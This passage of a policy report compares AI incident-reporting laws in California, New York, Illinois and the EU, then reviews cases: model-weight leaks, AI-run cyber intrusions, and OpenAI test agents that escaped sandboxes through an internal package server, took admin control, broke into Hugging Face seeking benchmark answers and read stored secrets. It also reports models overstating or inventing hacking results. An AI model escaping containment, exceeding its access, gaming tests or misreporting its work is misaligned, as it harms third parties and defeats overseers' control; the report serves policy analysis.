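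SB 53's reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last item is valuable because few other reporting laws require it. But SB 53 does not require the developer to name the weakness an intruder exploited, describe the model's abilities or explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. CISA's proposed federal rule would require much more information about the attack. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

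Members of the public can use the same reporting channel. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a hospital or researcher could report an incident with no assurance that an official would read the report.

Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Neither is required to share them, so CISA might never see a report that would help it warn other developers. From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' identities removed.

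SB 53 gives California some other ways to learn about weak security. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. The penalty for not following it is the same as for failing to report. They must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. None of these rules requires a developer to announce a theft of weights. But SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, so a developer that knew of a theft would take a legal risk if it kept assuring the public that its protections had worked.

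### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original law with one modelled closely on California's. Illinois followed on 6 July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

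Both laws use California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. They also share its threshold of 10^26 operations, its $500 million cutoff for large developers, its 24-hour rule for imminent danger and its exemption from public records requests. The stolen-weights case falls outside all three laws for the same reason. The laws differ in how fast a developer must report and to whom.

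| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that it occurred | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
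| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

In New York and Illinois, the earlier start of the reporting period may matter more than the shorter deadline. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. Under the other two laws, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A large developer that does business in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

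New York's RAISE Act also lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements. The Act's examples include "post-critical safety incident information" and plans for sharing information, but the list is not exhaustive. The office might try to use this power to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. Developers would probably object that a regulator cannot use its rules to replace the legislature's definition.

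From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the rules on frameworks. The audit doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reports. But it could reveal an incident that the developer should have reported, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must have access to the materials it reasonably needs. It might also reveal a theft that the developer didn't have to report, if the theft showed that the developer had departed from its own security practices.

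All three states let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, if the state has designated one. CIRCIA is unlikely to qualify even after CISA finishes its rule, because a designated rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. In Illinois, a designated rule must also require independent audits.

### Two separate duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction in an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

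The Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which serve particular sensitive purposes, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. These providers report to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and is the duty that matters for frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

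Article 55 requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no fixed number of days.

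The European Commission (2025) left Article 55 out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both articles use the guidance as a reference point anyway. A developer could be subject to both if it built its own model into a high-risk product. None of the three test cases involves a high-risk system, so Article 73 adds no reporting duty in any of them.

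Going by the Act's definition alone, a developer could make a good case that it need not report stolen weights. The theft has arguably done serious harm to the developer's property, since a very expensive secret is no longer secret. But the definition seems to require that the harm result from something that happens in an AI system. A thief who copies a file from a server has attacked a computer, and the model may not have been running at the time.

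### The reporting deadlines in the Code of Practice

The EU had experts draft a code on how developers can meet these obligations. The commitment on serious incidents in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines. The deadline depends on what the model's direct or indirect involvement led to.

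| First report due within | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" |
| 10 days | The death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

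The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must also report if it has no proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the outcome.

The provision with the five-day deadline fits the theft of model weights far better than anything in the American state laws. The brackets around "self-" indicate that it covers exfiltration by a human thief as well as by the model, and it does not require anyone to be injured. The model's involvement must have "led to" the breach, which clearly describes a model that copies itself out but is an odd way to describe a model that someone steals. However, the brackets would serve no purpose if the provision covered only models that exfiltrate themselves.

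A more serious objection rests on the Code's glossary, which gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. The Act defines "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, and a "serious cybersecurity breach" is not among them. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of those harms. But under the Code, signatories are to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Requiring a report of stolen weights only after the theft had led to one of those harms would largely defeat that purpose. A cautious signatory would report the theft, but it is uncertain whether a court would uphold a fine against one that didn't.

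In the AI-run intrusion case, the Code calls for the model's maker to report, which almost no cyber law does. The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is five days, even if the model was only indirectly involved. It could be two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation. China's rules on generative AI have a similar effect for services open to the public.

The maker can report only the incidents it knows about. Under the Code, signatories must therefore look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other outsiders to report them by telling them about any direct channels. A maker that found the hospital's name in the prompts of an account it had blocked for hacking would have good reason to suspect that its model was involved. If the criminal had used a stolen or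 open-weight copy, the maker would have no prompts to check.

Developers must also report much more detail than in California. The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. For the hospital's break-in, these reports would give the AI Office information about the model's role that the hospital cannot see.

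Signatories to the Code do not have to report near misses separately. They must consider near misses when they assess risks, and must include any patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses, in a report on a related serious incident.

### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to show compliance another way, and the Commission has said they may face more requests for information. A provider that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents, but it has not accepted the five-day deadline or the Code's wording on exfiltration, and it can more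 easily rely on the Act's narrower definition.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment on incidents. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developers were on the list.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Developers test and use their most powerful models before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. A model's weights are already worth stealing at this stage, and the model can already escape, so it matters whether Article 55 applies before release.

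The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available in the course of a commercial activity, for example through an API or a chatbot. In the model-failure case, the developer is testing a new model in isolation and has not offered it to anyone, so on a plain reading the Act does not apply to that testing.

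Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the exemption ends before release. It reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, external or internal, so a developer would lose the exemption once it deploys a system for its own staff. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, since Freshfields' list of ways to place a model on the market includes some internal uses. But a recital in the Act excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might be covered, while one that its researchers only experiment with probably would not be.

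Even if Apollo Research is right, the argument doesn't clearly help in the model-failure case, where the developer was still testing. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape into another company's network fits that definition poorly, even though the model is then in the real world.

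The best argument for earlier coverage is that parts of the Act make little sense if they start only on the day of release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Signatories to the Code likewise commit to completing a safety framework at least two weeks before they place a model on the market, and to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Under the Code, that lifecycle includes development before release. A signatory that did not report an escape during testing would struggle to reconcile this with its commitment. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so the Commission could fine the company only if Article 55 already applied.

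The same doubt applies to stolen weights. The exemption for testing is irrelevant if the thief takes a model that European customers already use. But if the thief takes its unreleased successor, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply to that model, even though it is likely to be the more dangerous of the two. California's law covers models whether or not they have been released, but it would not require a report of either theft unless someone got hurt.

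### The Commission's template and its enforcement powers

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. Its fields follow the Code's commitment on incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, and developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. Developers that have not signed the Code can use the form too, but it does not make clear which thefts or escapes they have to report.

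Article 55 was binding for a year before the Commission could enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power to evaluate models as one the Commission can use before release. A power to inspect does not by itself create a duty to report, but if the Commission can evaluate models before release, it would be strange for it to have no right to hear about incidents involving them.

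The AI Office unit responsible for this work had only 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web. They would have to read incident reports, judge whether developers had left anything out, and supervise compliance with the rest of the rules on general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure,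 and the recitals list model theft among the threats this protection must address.

On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The exemption for testing may depend on which versions were available there. By then, OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Euractiv, though a company can notify without conceding that it had to.

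The Commission's power to request information partly makes up for the doubts about what counts as a serious incident. It does not have to show that anything has gone wrong before asking a developer how it protects its weights, and it can fine developers for misleading answers. A precise question about past intrusions could therefore reveal a theft that the developer had decided it did not have to report. But the Commission would have to know to ask, and by then the thief might have had the weights for months.

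## Case reports: stolen models and intrusions carried out with AI

Most of these laws let a company judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. Past cases show how companies have used that judgement, but outsiders can study only the incidents that somebody disclosed, not the thefts that a developer missed or kept quiet about. The cases below can therefore show that a kind of incident happens and how it came to light, but not how common it is.

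### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, relies on two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

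At a company meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff that an internal forum had been hacked. They also told the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out in July 2024, about fifteen months later.

The same two people said the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason resembles the test in state breach laws, which depends on whose data an intruder took. The second is harder for a company to judge alone. An intelligence agency that was told about the intrusion could compare it with others it knew about.

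No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The company was not publicly traded, CISA had not yet proposed its rule, and a forum about AI research was unlikely to contain the kinds of personal information that state breach laws protect.

The same intrusion today might be reportable under some of the newer laws. The EU's rule on trade secrets fits it well if OpenAI is a covered provider in a country that has adopted NIS2. CISA's proposed rule might also cover it, because CISA regards persistent access by an unauthorised outsider as a typical example of a substantial loss of confidentiality. California's SB 53 would not cover it, because the hacker never reached any weights.

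After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. The breach became public only because insiders were willing to take a personal risk. Aschenbrenner alluded to it on a podcast after his dismissal, and the two people who gave the Times the details insisted on anonymity.

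### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Complete model weights have leaked at least twice, though neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the public message board 4chan. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, and in June two US senators wrote to its chief executive questioning the company's handling of the release.

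In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that miqu was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The Mistral leaker's employer had permission to hold the weights, and the LLaMA leaker probably did too, but neither had permission to pass them on. Most reporting duties depend on an incident in the reporting company's own systems, so a developer whose weights leak from a customer's or university's computer can argue that it has suffered no such incident. The customer may have suffered one, but the secret it lost belongs to someone else, and the customer may not be a covered entity.

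SB 53 fits this situation better because it covers the exfiltration of weights without specifying whose computers they were on. It still would not have required a report of either leak, because nobody is known to have been injured and both models were far below its threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meta used less than a hundredth of that amount to train the largest LLaMA model.

No reporting law appears to have required Meta or Mistral to report the leaks of their models to a government. The SEC's rule on material incidents took effect nine months after the LLaMA leak, and Mistral had no listed shares. The EU adopted its rule on trade secrets only in October 2024. Governments heard about both leaks anyway because the leakers published the files. A thief who wanted to use the weights privately would have had no reason to publish them.

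### The Google engineer

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was founding an AI company in China at the time and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

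The material described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. The department's description does not mention any model's weights.

According to the original indictment, Google discovered Ding's uploads at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented a Chinese start-up to investors in Beijing. He had downloaded the files to his own computer earlier that month. A reporting deadline that ran from Google's discovery of the theft would have started about nineteen months after the first upload.

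The public learned of the case in March 2024, when prosecutors charged Ding. The FBI credited its collaboration with Google, but no reporting law clearly required the company to report the theft. The SEC's rule had taken effect in December 2023, but Alphabet could reasonably argue that the theft was not material to a company of its size. CISA's proposed rule would probably treat a similar theft as reportable, as its flash drive example suggests.

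The theft provisions in the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only model weights. These laws would therefore not cover a theft like Ding's, even if it led to someone getting hurt, unless the harm met one of their other definitions. This limit is questionable, because a model can be outdated within months, while plans for the machines that train models may help a rival for years.

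Prosecutions bring few such thefts to light. An FBI official called Ding's the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but some incidents have come close. An outsider broke into OpenAI but took only descriptions of its technology. An insider took secrets from Google, but they concerned infrastructure. The weights of LLaMA and miqu leaked, but through people who already had access to them.

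These cases also suggest that the absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI kept a lesser theft from the public for more than a year, and Google took more than a year and a half to discover a theft by one of its own employees.

### The distillation campaigns

Developers have been much more willing to talk about distillation by their rivals. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appeared in a report that Fox News obtained first. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Both disclosures were voluntary. A developer can win sympathy and government help by accusing a foreign competitor of copying, but admitting that its weights were stolen would mostly raise questions about its security.

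In April 2026, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios said the administration would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, including the tactics used. Writers at Lawfare welcomed the government's quick response but were "underwhelmed" by the specific actions. A memo of this kind does not require private companies to report anything.

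In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their own advisory. They dated the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. If that date is right, distillation on this scale had gone on for well over a year before the public accusations of 2026. The advisory leaves open how much the developers noticed at the time.

None of the breach and cyber reporting laws discussed above mentions distillation or clearly treats it as an incident. The advisory describes the distillers as gaining "unauthorized access", a phrase found in many of these laws, but largely because they broke terms of use, evaded safeguards and got around geographic restrictions.

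Even if using a network of proxies to get around a block counts as unauthorised access, it is hard to identify any confidential information that the developer lost. It would be easier if distillers hijacked genuine customers' accounts, because they could then read those customers' prompts.

Adding distillation to a reporting law would require a careful definition. In testimony to a Senate committee in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that the technique is "not inherently nefarious". Academics commonly distil commercial models for research. If developers had to report any large-scale collection of a model's answers, they would end up reporting ordinary customers, but a rule based on the distiller's intentions would require them to know who was behind the accounts.

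Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation. Guidance could help Congress define these attacks and help developers recognise and describe them consistently, but it would not by itself require developers to report them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

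Anthropic reported the best-documented example of an AI-run intrusion. In mid-September 2025, it detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

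Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and told "relevant authorities", which it did not name. It disclosed the campaign to the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

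American law did not clearly require any of this. The intruders were Anthropic's customers and had not broken into Anthropic's systems, the company's shares were not yet listed, and California's SB 53 was not yet in force. China's generative AI measures, which require providers to report crimes by their customers, apply to services offered to the public in China.

The EU AI Act is the only law that might have applied. Its duty to report serious incidents had been binding since August 2025, and Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a cyberattack that involved their model. If the Code's deadline applied, Anthropic had to report to the AI Office before its investigation ended.

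There are several reasons to doubt that it did. Espionage may not cause any of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025, and Anthropic did not specify which version of Claude the group used. The AI Office may have been one of the "relevant authorities", but the published account doesn't make this clear. Outsiders can't tell whether the disclosure was voluntary or partly compulsory.

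The organisations the group broke into had separate reporting duties, which depended on what kind of organisation they were and what they lost. An American federal civilian agency had to report to CISA, but a private American company did not. Listed companies might have had to report under the SEC's rule, and European ones under NIS2.

Anthropic's notices could have started some of these deadlines, because an outsider's alert matters under both the EU regulation for cloud providers and India's six-hour rule. A voluntary warning from a model's maker can therefore create a legal duty for a victim that had noticed nothing. But no law discussed so far clearly requires the maker to contact the victim.

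Anthropic's evidence also has gaps, because the company could see only how the group used Claude. Claude's output overstated its results and sometimes contained invented ones, such as passwords it had supposedly obtained that did not work. A regulator that relied on the transcripts alone could record thefts that never happened. The victim's logs could show whether the data left its network.

Anthropic has continued to publish such accounts. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a research catalogue of malicious software, links to another misuse report from September 2026 and lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups and operations beside it. The increase in published accounts could reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks there were.

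### The intrusions of autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach reportedly carried out by an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales*, the agent used a well-known language model, logged in, and then searched the application for weaknesses on its own until it could change personal data and open invoices.

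This is the clearest case of an existing law, here the GDPR, bringing an AI-run intrusion to a government's attention. The victim mentioned the AI agent, and the agency considered that detail important enough to publish. The agency cautioned that the information came from the victim and still needed analysis. It added that the attacker's use of a particular model did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider.

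Two months later, the European Commission confirmed that it had been hit by an AI-assisted attack. It took some services offline to contain the incident and had no evidence of a data breach (Arghire, 2026, *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*). EU institutions are outside NIS2 but have a similar regulation of their own, which requires them to warn CERT-EU, their joint response team, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A service interruption can be significant even if the attacker takes nothing. The regulation does not require institutions to announce publicly that AI was involved, so the Commission probably chose to disclose that.

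The other public cases from that autumn came from security researchers. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign against a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. The research group Malbear Labs published its findings on 8 November. It had been scanning the internet for unprotected folders and found one belonging to the attacker, which contained more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions.

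The transcripts showed that the operator had left most of the work to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent extracted dozens of sets of credentials and reported reaching subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with any victim, or whether the agent had entered all 13 organisations. The agent's own reports are weak evidence of what it took, given how often Claude overstated its successes in 2025.

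If the claims about patient records are accurate, and the victims are in the EU or the UK, the healthcare organisation would have to notify its data protection authority and probably the patients. The telecom provider might owe a separate report under NIS2. Authorities do not normally publish such notifications, so the victims may have complied even though no report from them is public.

DeepSeek may not have known about the attack. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so an attacker can run one on rented or private computers. Mascellino does not say whether this attacker did so or used DeepSeek's own service. If the attacker ran the model independently, a duty on model makers to report misuse would have produced no report.

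On 1 December, Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the intruders used CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform meant for security testing. They reached subscriber records and planted malicious files on three more servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The records included names, addresses, telephone numbers and account details, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The GDPR protects all of these. California's breach law would probably require no notice, because none of them is on its list of sensitive items.

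Microsoft found similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. One of the main purposes of central incident reporting is to find such links, and here a private company with access to many customers' systems found them. Microsoft did not name the victims or describe the attack as fully autonomous.

### Whether the victims could tell that AI was involved

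Victims can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI, as the Spanish organisation and the European Commission both concluded in their cases. In the other cases, the victims could not see the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the prompts, and Malbear had the attacker's folder. Microsoft connected the intrusion at the internet provider to a copy of CyberStrikeAI that the attacker was running.

A similar accident exposed a campaign in July 2026. An attacker was using a DeepSeek model with an open-source agent program, and the agent mistakenly published its working folder on the internet. According to Breached.company, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the attack logs in that folder and would not otherwise have detected the operation. The logs included the model's written reasoning. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how the model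 at one point judged its current targets unpromising and, without instruction from its operator, chose a different kind of software to attack. A victim would have seen the intrusion but not that a model had chosen the target.

The traces that AI leaves on a victim's network can be ambiguous. The group that used Claude relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which human attackers use too. It made several requests per second, faster than a person could type commands, but conventional automated tools are also fast. A more distinctive sign of AI is a quick change of approach when something fails. When security software blocked the agent in the telecom attack, the agent tried another method without waiting for its operator, and it wrote its own replacement for a tool that the defences had stopped. A skilled human can do the same, though usually more slowly.

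The Spanish agency could identify the first AI agent attack reported to it only because the victim had recognised the agent and mentioned it. Earlier victims may have reported similar attacks to the agency as ordinary intrusions.

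## Case report: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the closest real match for the model-failure case. The evidence is unusually good because both companies published technical accounts, outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour, and state attorneys general demanded documents. But little of what the public knows was disclosed under an incident reporting law.

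### From a note in May to two announcements in July

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. To let the models install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet even when the models could not. The table mostly follows the log in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An "agent" here is a running copy of a model that carries out a multi-step task.

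| Date | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents make themselves administrators of Artifactory | An alert goes off, and OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
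| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from the agents makes Artifactory crash | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face, having stopped the attack, announces it |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
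| 20 July | – | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents began misusing Artifactory when they could not finish their tasks. The agent that left the note on 12 May needed a file that it could not reach from its sandbox. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. Two weeks later, agents worked out how to make Artifactory fetch web pages for them and shared what they learned.

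The July attack had a similar cause. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in the platform to run code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets.

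The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. They went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Eight days later, on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert that led it to the agents the next day. But one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access almost eight weeks earlier.

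OpenAI also had two chances in between to stop the agents. Staff investigating the 27 June alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control of Artifactory. They removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used, but the agents found another within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response.

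In late May, some OpenAI employees knew that agents were reaching the internet, but the people who later handled the security incident apparently did not understand what this meant. If a reporting deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident or "becomes aware" of it, a regulator would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

The last alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders began shutting down the tests only about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own cloud storage.

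OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Küsters is more sceptical in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, pointing out that finding a suspicious passage afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm while millions of runs are under way.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring raised the alarm, and responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil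 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. The accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving before Hugging Face helped it confirm where they had been. In both accounts, Hugging Face found the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help.

Hugging Face also went to the authorities first. On 16 July, the company announced that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues (2026), it reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and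 Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports this statement, gives no names or dates.

Hugging Face's report therefore did much of what cyber reporting laws are meant to do, though no law had clearly required it. The company could tell that its attacker was an AI agent, but not whose agent it was until OpenAI called.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company's offices.

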